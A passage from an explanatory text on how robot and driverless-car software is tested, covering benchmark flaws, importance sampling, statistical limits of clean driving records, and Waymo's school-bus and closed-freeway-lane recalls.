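A low score can also mislead. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks had test parameters appended to the instruction, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised one small model's success rate on the object tasks from 7.3% to 59.0%. The scores of eight of the ten models changed by no more than 8.2 points, so the flaw mostly affects comparisons that include the other two.

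### Rare scenarios for driving software

Driving researchers have built similar tests for planners. For *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues first searched existing recordings for hard cases and found 51 scenes in which a leading planner, PDM-Closed, scored below 60 out of 100. In 28 of these, faults in the simulation caused the low score, for example because the car began off the road or simulated traffic ran a red light.

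The interPlan test adds obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to recorded scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types, including crash sites, roadworks and lane changes in heavy traffic. None of the planners trained on these scenarios. PDM-Closed did best of the existing planners on interPlan, scoring 42 overall and zero at crash sites, compared with 92 on ordinary scenes.

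The planner scored 62 on the lane changes, although it can't change lanes and never reached the required one. The scoring rewards comfort and safety as well as reaching the goal, so a score of 42 does not mean that the planner completed 42% of the scenarios. Scores have risen slowly. The best planner in a July 2026 comparison, *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues), scored 45.92 on what appears to be the same set of 80 scenarios.

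*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took its rare cases from Waymo's driving logs. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, an automatic search picked out 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The dataset has 4,021 short recordings in 11 categories, such as debris, cyclists and vehicles that cut in. The test portion includes some cities that appear nowhere else in the dataset. However, most of the categories came from a list of known hazards, so the rare cases are mostly of kinds that were already listed.

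A planner under test receives the camera images up to a critical moment and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already given three possible paths scores from 0 to 10. After three seconds and again after five, the planner earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

for each rated path. Here s is the raters' score, and m is the larger of the planner's forward and sideways distances from that path, each divided by a permitted distance. At 11 metres per second or faster, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The planner keeps its best result at each of the two moments, and the rule averages them and raises any average below 4 to 4.

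A path that strays from a perfect one by 1.5 times the permitted distance would score 3.2, which is raised to 4. A path that turns the wrong way into traffic also scores 4.

The best system that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.986 in 2025. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135 in October. On the hand-picked difficult cases, a smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.251, compared with 8.060 overall.

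These numbers are hard to convert into a measure of safety. An average of 8.135, for example, could come from 83% of paths scoring 9 and 17% scoring 4. The planner also never drives the path it proposes, so the test can't show whether it would recover from a small error or make it worse.

### How tests wear out

Even a good test loses value as developers use it. Suppose a team compares 100 versions of its software on the same 1,000 cases, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. By chance alone, the best version will probably score about 92.4%. If the team chooses that version and reports its score, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

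The effect may be small in practice. When Jiang and colleagues generated new starting positions for LIBERO by the official method, the success rates of three models changed by less than one percentage point. They found a much larger problem in CALVIN, where a robot arm attempts chains of five tasks. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers chose other places from the training range, X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17. Developers had improved their models' scores on the narrow test more than their skill across the training range.

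Test cases lose their value as out-of-sample tests faster when engineers use them to guide repairs. Once engineers have used the swerving cyclist to repair the planner, that scenario becomes a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that the failure has not come back. Passing it is then only weak evidence that the planner can handle similar scenarios.

Suppose the planner fails in 1,000 variants of the swerve and the engineers have found 20 of them. A narrow repair might fix those 20 and 30 similar variants, while a broad one might fix 900, including the 20. Both repairs pass every regression test. On 100 variants drawn at random from the original 1,000, the planner would fail about 95 times with the narrow repair and about ten times with the broad one. Similarly, a repair to how a robotaxi treats stopped school buses has to work at stops its engineers never studied.

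Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs of altered tasks, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The researchers made the training tasks with the same tools as the test, so for this model LIBERO-Plus became closer to a test on new draws from its training distribution. The benchmark's leaderboard therefore has a separate group for models trained without LIBERO-Plus data, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026).

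Retraining can also damage skills that the standard test doesn't measure. In one task, Ide and colleagues retrained π0.5 on extra demonstrations. It still succeeded every time with the object in its usual place, but its success with the object elsewhere fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. When they used LIBERO's own human demonstrations, the drop was smaller and averaged 6.6 percentage points across ten tasks.

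### Repair anyway, and keep some cases sealed

Even a narrow repair is still worth making if it removes some danger without creating more elsewhere. If one type of swerve would have caused ten collisions a year and a repair prevents nine, people are safer whether or not anyone measures the improvement.

Nie and colleagues provide evidence that repairs can carry over to different cases. They trained a traffic model to cause trouble for an existing planner, then trained the planner to cope with that traffic. The planner's interPlan score rose from 40.95 to 45.92, and it improved on seven of the eight types of scenario. Its score on a random set of ordinary scenes also rose slightly, from 90.04 to 90.71. Without the part of the training that protects ordinary driving, the score on ordinary scenes fell to 88.60. The gains are modest and were measured in simulation.

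Repeated repair can therefore reduce risk, but twenty passes on the old regression tests don't show by how much, because the software was repaired to pass them. Engineers can measure that with new cases that someone outside the repair team collects and keeps secret until the software is finished. If the repaired planner then handles 100 randomly chosen swerves without a failure, the success-run formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate for such swerves, at 95% confidence.

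Waymo's dataset comes close to this arrangement, because the company withholds the raters' scores for the test portion. But a public leaderboard still gives developers feedback on their submissions, and some train directly on the scoring rule, as Xu and colleagues report for the best system they describe. A stricter arrangement would limit each team to a few attempts and replace the cases regularly, which is expensive if each case needs a test track and a crew.

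A method that takes less work is to split the failures a search has already found. If a program finds 40 ways to make the robot hit a cyclist, an engineer can give the repair team 20 chosen at random and withhold the rest. If the repaired planner still fails in 15 of the withheld cases, the repair was too narrow. Once the team studies those 15 to find out why, they become part of the sample too.

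## Estimating how often the machine will fail

A repaired planner that still fails in 15 of 20 withheld swerves has a 75% failure rate on those tests. To predict how often the robot will hit cyclists in use, engineers also need to know how often cyclists swerve like that.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write this for driverless cars as a sum over types of scenario:

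θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

θ is the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, θᵢ is the probability of failure in a scenario of type i, and Opᵢ is the share of ordinary driving that type i makes up. A stress test can help engineers measure θᵢ. They have to get Opᵢ from the operational profile.

### Weighting each test by how often it would happen

Engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests they chose for difficulty if they know how strongly they favoured the difficult cases. The method is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the machine crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

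Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) over scenarios drawn from the test. So engineers give each drawn scenario a weight of p(x) / q(x), add up the weights of those that ended in a crash, and divide by the number of scenarios drawn. The test must include every scenario that could cause a crash in ordinary use, or the estimate will be too low.

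For example, suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously once per million kilometres. Engineers simulate 10,000 runs of one kilometre each and include a dangerous cut-in in 10% of them. The car crashes in 30 of those 1,000 runs and in none of the others. Each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimated crash rate is

30 × 0.00001 / 10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre

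or three crashes in 100 million kilometres. The raw count, 30 crashes in 10,000 kilometres, is 100,000 times as high. If the engineers had waited for cut-ins to happen naturally, they would have needed about a billion kilometres to see 30 crashes.

With 30 crashes, the 95% range from chance alone is about 2.0 to 4.3 crashes per 100 million kilometres. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't correct an error in the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If dangerous cut-ins happen once per 200,000 kilometres, the true crash rate is 15 per 100 million kilometres, five times the estimate. The frequency is also hard to measure. If a fleet recorded four dangerous cut-ins in four million kilometres, the rate could be estimated only as between about 0.3 and 2.6 per million kilometres, a ninefold range.

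The Arrhenius factor depends on an assumed number in a similar way, but more steeply, because the activation energy sits in an exponent.

The weights also have to reflect how severe the cut-ins are. Suppose half of the simulated ones left a gap of less than five metres, and these caused 28 of the 30 crashes, but only a tenth of real dangerous cut-ins are that close. Then the share of real cut-ins that would end in a crash is not 3% but

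0.1 × 28/500 + 0.9 × 2/500 = 0.92%

and the estimate falls from three crashes in 100 million kilometres to about 0.9.

Finally, the result covers only crashes that follow a cut-in. The other 9,000 runs have a weight of about 1.1 each, so a single crash among them would have raised the estimate to more than one crash per 10,000 kilometres, about 3,700 times as high. 9,000 kilometres is also far too short to rule out other kinds of crash. Importance sampling can therefore give a precise answer that is much too low if engineers concentrate on one danger and overlook a more common one.

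### Programs that learn which traffic to simulate

Setting the share of cut-ins by hand works for one known danger. In traffic with many cars, a program can learn which situations to make more common. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this with the cross-entropy method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Their program simulates several thousand runs, picks out the most dangerous, such as the worst 1%, and adjusts the simulated traffic to make similar runs more likely. After repeating this many times, it draws a final set of runs and weights them as in the cut-in example.

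The tested car drove on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, which were controlled by neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic there. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up over real driving of 10 to 300 times per processor, but much of this comes from running simulations faster than real time and many at once.

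The comparison with ordinary sampling looks less favourable once it includes the cost of learning. For one rare event, with a lidar-based driving system, the results were:

| Method | Runs used for learning | Runs used for the estimate | Estimate per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 500,000 | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
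| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

Judging from the last row, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6, so in this case the researchers could have got a more precise answer from the same number of runs by skipping the learning. The method does better when learning takes fewer runs or the event is rarer. For a camera-based system, learning took only 20,000 runs.

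O'Kelly and colleagues defined a "dangerous event" as a low time to collision. They measured this from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes more prominent than front or rear collisions. They also chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. They acknowledge that their method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate, though it can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is wrong.

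Long simulations create another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If each of 100 steps has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.25, the weight of the whole run can be anywhere from 0.0000000002 to about 5 billion. A few runs may then dominate the average. *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles with Naturalistic and Adversarial Environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by letting the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time and behave aggressively only at selected moments. Every unaltered step has a weight of 1, so only the selected moments change the weight of the run. In a highway simulation, this cut the required distance by several orders of magnitude.

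In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars only on the moments that matter for safety. They then tested a real car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and report that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Both studies describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they match what ordinary sampling from the same traffic model would give. The estimates are still wrong if the traffic model is wrong, for example if real drivers cut in five times as often as it assumes.

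Weights also can't correct a simulator in which the car crashes too rarely. Zhao and colleagues propose checking that failure rates from simulation and from the road agree within a stated margin. In their invented example, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but calculate only 83%. After they improve the simulator, it passes, and 50,000 further simulations give a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

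That range applies to the simulator. For the real car, 17 near misses in 500 scenarios are compatible with any rate from about 2% to 5%, and more simulation doesn't narrow this without separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. The problem is worse for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces almost none may pass.

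### What a clean record can show

Engineers who don't trust a traffic model can drive the machine in representative conditions and count failures. If there are none, the success-run formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For a low rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is almost exactly e^(−λn), and setting this to 5% gives the 95% limit:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

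If a delivery robot makes 3,000 representative crossings without getting stuck, its engineers can claim at 95% confidence that it gets stuck on no more than one crossing in 1,000. Statisticians call the method behind this estimate the rule of three.

Deaths on the road are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that theirs was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events:

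| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, because one death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance.

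Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

In a mailing-list exchange that Chambers (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, 275 million miles would take just over five months. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all. Putting 100,000 cars on the road assumes that somebody has already decided they are safe enough.

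Test drives can't show before launch that a car's death rate is low enough, but a company can measure its record after launch. Waymo, for example, publishes its crash rates with 95% confidence intervals.

The human benchmark can be uncertain too. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used New York's taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle matches that rate takes 401 million miles without such a crash. But because seven is a small count, the 95% range for the taxis' true rate runs from one crash per 65 million miles to one per 334 million, and the required test distance ranges from about 200 million miles to a billion.

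Koopman and Wagner note that such calculations assume that the test miles are representative and that failures are random and independent. If a fleet has driven only on dry roads, its miles provide almost no evidence about wet ones. The software also has to stay the same. Chambers argues that any change to a line of code or to a number in a neural network invalidates claims based on earlier operation. That goes too far, because correcting the text on a passenger's screen does not invalidate the car's braking record. But engineers need a reason to believe that a change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and retraining a network can alter its behaviour in any situation.

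### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software has to meet very strict reliability targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years each for 1,000 identical computers.

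Butler and Finelli rejected two ways around this, one of which is to plot how failures become rarer as programmers fix defects, and extend the trend. They found that this still requires too much testing. Zhao and colleagues also warn that models that extend such trends are especially unreliable for software that rarely fails, and that even a model that usually fits a system well can sometimes be badly wrong.

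Engineers can also have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can take over when the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of one version's failures come from situations that also defeat the other, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, both versions will fail together about once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often. Engineers can't confirm independence by testing, because they would have to observe joint failures as rare as the ones they are trying to rule out.

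Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied Bayesian inference to the problem, which starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. In the exchange that Chambers quotes, Strigini summarizes their finding that an airliner's limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already had in an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

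A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves without prior knowledge. If a tester begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the revised belief about λ has the density t e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure is then

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards. So a tester who knows nothing else about a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

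Less demanding targets are practical to test. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in all, and that they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. The robot's 3,000 crossings would take one machine only a month at 100 a day, but a target for fatal accidents is much harder to test.

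### Adding what engineers already believe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything about a car except the miles it has driven, including its makers' careful design and years of testing. Bayesian inference can include this prior knowledge, but it ordinarily requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can fully justify. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked what follows if an expert states only part of their belief about the failure rate. Later work calls this approach conservative Bayesian inference. It considers every full set of beliefs that fits the expert's partial statement, updates each with the test results, and keeps the least favourable answer.

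Suppose the engineers have a prior confidence c that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and want to be 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate. In the least favourable case, the good cars are only just good enough, with a rate ε exactly a tenth of the human rate h, and the bad ones have a rate barely above h, so they are as hard as possible to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence is

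c e^(−εn) / [c e^(−εn) + (1 − c) e^(−hn)]

Setting this to 0.95 gives the required distance:

| Confidence before the road test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers who begin with 90% confidence need little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while those who begin with 50% need slightly more than the full 275 million. (The engineers' 95% measures belief, while Kalra and Paddock's limits how often the method would mislead, so the two are not the same.) The last row shows that an expert who is confident enough at the start needs no road test. This is the danger of the method, because the claim is only as good as the reasons for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues say that finding suitable starting beliefs for driverless cars remains an open problem, and Strigini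 concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All of these calculations treat failures as events of one kind. Engineers may also want to know how likely the machine is to meet something completely new, such as a runaway parade balloon. They can estimate this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose the robot company has logged 1,000 unexpected events and sorted them into kinds, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. Imagine removing one event at random and asking whether the remaining 999 include another of the same kind. The answer is no only if the removed event was one of those 40, so the chance is 40/1,000, or 4%. The Good–Turing estimate uses this as the probability that the next event will be of a kind that isn't in the log:

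P(new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events)

If an unexpected event happens on one crossing in 500, a fleet making 100,000 crossings a day will have 200 such events daily. At first, about eight of them will be of a new kind.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. If they treat each Halloween costume as a separate kind, nearly everything is new, but almost nothing is if they count them all as pedestrians. The estimate also assumes that the events are independent and that the world doesn't change, so engineers can't use it to predict what will happen when the company moves to another city. The 4% is the probability of a new kind of event, which may be a harmless balloon or a collapsed bridge, so it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

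### The heavy-tail argument

Even if the company perfectly repairs every kind of failure in its log, the unseen 4% remains. Whether further testing will soon remove most of it depends on how this risk is divided. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that the risk may be spread over a huge number of rare surprises. In that case, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the car acceptably safe.

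The arithmetic follows from a formula that Frankl and colleagues use for testing under ordinary conditions. If surprise i happens with probability qᵢ per kilometre, and engineers perfectly repair every kind they see during n kilometres, the expected rate of the remaining surprises is

Σ qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ

Imagine two cars that each meet one dangerous surprise per 1,000 kilometres. For one car, the surprises are of ten fairly common kinds. For the other, they are of 100,000 very rare kinds:

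| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10,000 km | Once per 100 million km |
| Surprises remaining after 1 million km | Practically none | 99% |
| After 100 million km | Practically none | 37% |
| After 460 million km | Practically none | 1% |

After a million kilometres, engineers have made about 1,000 successful repairs to the second car but improved its safety by only 1%. They could detect this problem with the Good–Turing estimate, because about 990 of their 1,000 events would be of kinds seen only once.

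Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably not include a grand prize, since the odds are one in 292,201,338, yet the prize is the most important thing about the lottery. The chance of dying in a car crash per mile driven is roughly the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets. Squair (2018) points out in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* that events too rare to appear in a small test fleet can therefore appear regularly in a large one. A larger fleet also lets engineers find and fix the causes sooner, but passengers and other road users face the risk until then.

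The argument is sound if the tail is that heavy, which Koopman expects but does not measure. It also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure what it is seeing might handle thousands of kinds that nobody has recorded. If slowing down worked for 90% of the unseen surprises, it would help the second car more than 200 million kilometres of individual repairs. Koopman similarly proposes that the car should detect when it has met a surprise, so that it can request help from a remote assistant. But machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not request help.

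### When hunting for defects makes the machine safer

Engineers with a limited number of tests have to decide whether to sample ordinary use or hunt for defects with stress tests. Frankl and colleagues compared the two by the failure probability that remains after testing and repair. Take a program with one defect, which causes a failure with probability q in an ordinary trial and d in a stress test. If engineers repair the defect perfectly once they see it, the expected failure probability after T tests is

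q(1 − q)ᵀ with ordinary sampling, and q(1 − d)ᵀ with stress tests

If a stress test and an ordinary test cost the same, stress testing is better exactly when d, the probability that a stress test reveals the defect, is greater than q, the probability that an ordinary test does. If the costs differ and both probabilities are small, stress testing is better when d times the number of stress tests the budget allows exceeds q times the number of ordinary tests it allows. For example, a track test that costs 20 times as much as an ordinary trial is worth choosing only if it is more than 20 times as likely to reveal the defect.

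If engineers divide their tests equally among 50 types of scenario, each type gets 2% of the tests. If floods make up 0.01% of ordinary driving, a defect that appears only in floods has 200 times as many chances to appear as it would in tests sampled from ordinary driving. But a defect that appears only when the car is following other traffic, which might be 40% of driving, has one-twentieth as many chances.

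When a machine has several defects, testers hunting for them may keep repairing ones that almost never cause a failure in use. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the defects were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

One of Frankl and colleagues' examples has a large defect that causes a failure in 1% of ordinary trials and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1% each. The total failure probability is 1.5%, and the target is 1% or less. To reach it, testers have to find either the large defect or all five small ones. They have six tests. When hunting, they spend one on each defect and have a 1% chance of finding the large one:

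| Method | Chance of finding at least one defect | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling ordinary use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Hunting, certain to find each small defect | 100% | 100% |
| Hunting, 70% chance for each small defect | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Hunting, 50% chance for each small defect | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Hunting, certain for four small defects, 1% for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

In the fourth row, testers who hunt for defects almost always find one, yet they reach the target less often than testers who sample ordinary use and usually find none. Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and its failure rates are far higher than a safety-critical system's. But it shows why the number of defects found is a poor measure of progress.

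The better method can also change during a project. In another example, the program has one defect that causes a failure in one trial in 1,000 and 19 defects that each cause a failure in one trial in 10,000. Hunting for defects is good at finding the largest one but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, hunting leaves an average failure probability of 0.00226, slightly lower than the 0.00250 left by ordinary sampling. The two methods are equal after about 1,318 tests, when each leaves 0.00193. After 10,000 tests, ordinary sampling leaves 0.0007, while hunting still leaves 0.0019. The testers can't tell when to switch, because that depends on defects they haven't found.

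This favours using both methods for the delivery robot, starting with stress tests for failures that would hurt people, followed by enough ordinary crossings to reveal common defects such as the one at the damp kerb. If a machine already fails very rarely, ordinary sampling will reveal almost nothing, so hunting for failures is the only kind of testing that offers much hope of improving it. But Frankl and colleagues point out that even a successful hunt can't show how reliable the machine has become.

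## What happened on the road after tests and fixes

Waymo's driverless taxis offer an unusual chance to see what happens after a company fixes a failure, because a US safety recall produces a public report even when the fix is only a software update. Waymo has recalled cars for driving past stopped school buses and for driving into closed freeway lanes, and both kinds of incident continued after it updated the software. Even so, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

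### A rule about not blocking buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from getting in the way of school buses, city buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding the bus up, and would then drive on past the flashing lights.

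Waymo gave this explanation in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the new version. As with the Schiaparelli lander, the failure came from how two parts worked together, so testing each part separately might have missed it.

The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on September 22, 2025, soon after most of the fleet received the new version. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its whole left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

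Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix that stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company released the fix between November 5 and November 17, ahead of its normal schedule. Waymo told NHTSA that the release followed "successful validation" but did not describe the tests. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

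### What Austin's cameras recorded

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and it kept recording violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on November 24, cited a letter from the district listing 19 incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted five violations after Waymo told it on November 5 that the update was in place. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars did not receive it until November 17. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours, and Waymo declined.

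By the middle of January there had been 24 violations. By a rough count of school days, 19 came in the first 65 days of term, before late November, and five in the next 23. The rate went from one every three and a half school days to one every four and a half. These numbers are too small to tell whether the repair helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said he had offered the buses for further testing of the software, and that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo instead called the session "collaborative data collection"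 on light patterns and conditions. Nobody had set a pass mark, so the later violations were not failures by cars that had passed an acceptance test.

Even as a test, four hours would have shown little. If the updated software still failed at one stopped bus in 200, and the two cars made 100 approaches between them, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰). A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic that might cause the software to treat the car as blocking someone.

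Some of the violations may have had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired, and the repair would not have fixed it. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the district's videos from the first week of classes in August, weeks before most cars had the version that Waymo blamed.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One later violation, on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and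 a fourth car passed while it waited for the answer. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed.

The driving software had correctly stopped the vehicle and kept it stopped until a remote assistant gave the software wrong information, so the November repair could not have helped. Engineers could test remote assistants fairly cheaply by showing them recorded camera views of buses with their signals on and off and counting the wrong answers.

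The software's design still matters, because a wrong "no" can endanger a child, which is worse than the short wait caused by a wrong "yes". Waymo could therefore require a second opinion before a car drives past anything its cameras classify as a school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating other Austin incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

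### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is also examining what caused these later incidents, and it has not found that the repair failed.

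Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so "most" could mean six out of ten or 60 out of 100. The published counts don't settle this. Claims Journal gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, but according to Education Week (2026), Austin's district had already reported 24 by January and Atlanta's had reported nine. Austin's first 19 were on record a week after the rollout of the fix ended, so most of them probably happened before the fix. If NHTSA included them, it must also know of many later incidents.

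Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is good evidence of progress. There were roughly as many school days between the start of April and early November as in the period when Austin recorded its 24 violations, so at the old rate the city would have recorded about two dozen more. Even if only half of those had led to a citation, receiving none by chance would be very unlikely.

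However, not every violation leads to a citation. The first event in Waymo's recall report did not, and Waymo found it by monitoring its fleet. The improvement could also come from changes unrelated to how the software reacts to a bus, such as keeping cars off certain streets at certain times. Waymo has not published the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Closed freeway lanes

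The freeway failures went through more rounds of repair. The dates and numbers for the first two groups come from the reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA in June and July 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of closures and responded to them |
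| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software |
| October 1 to November 9 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway rides in every city and filed a second recall |

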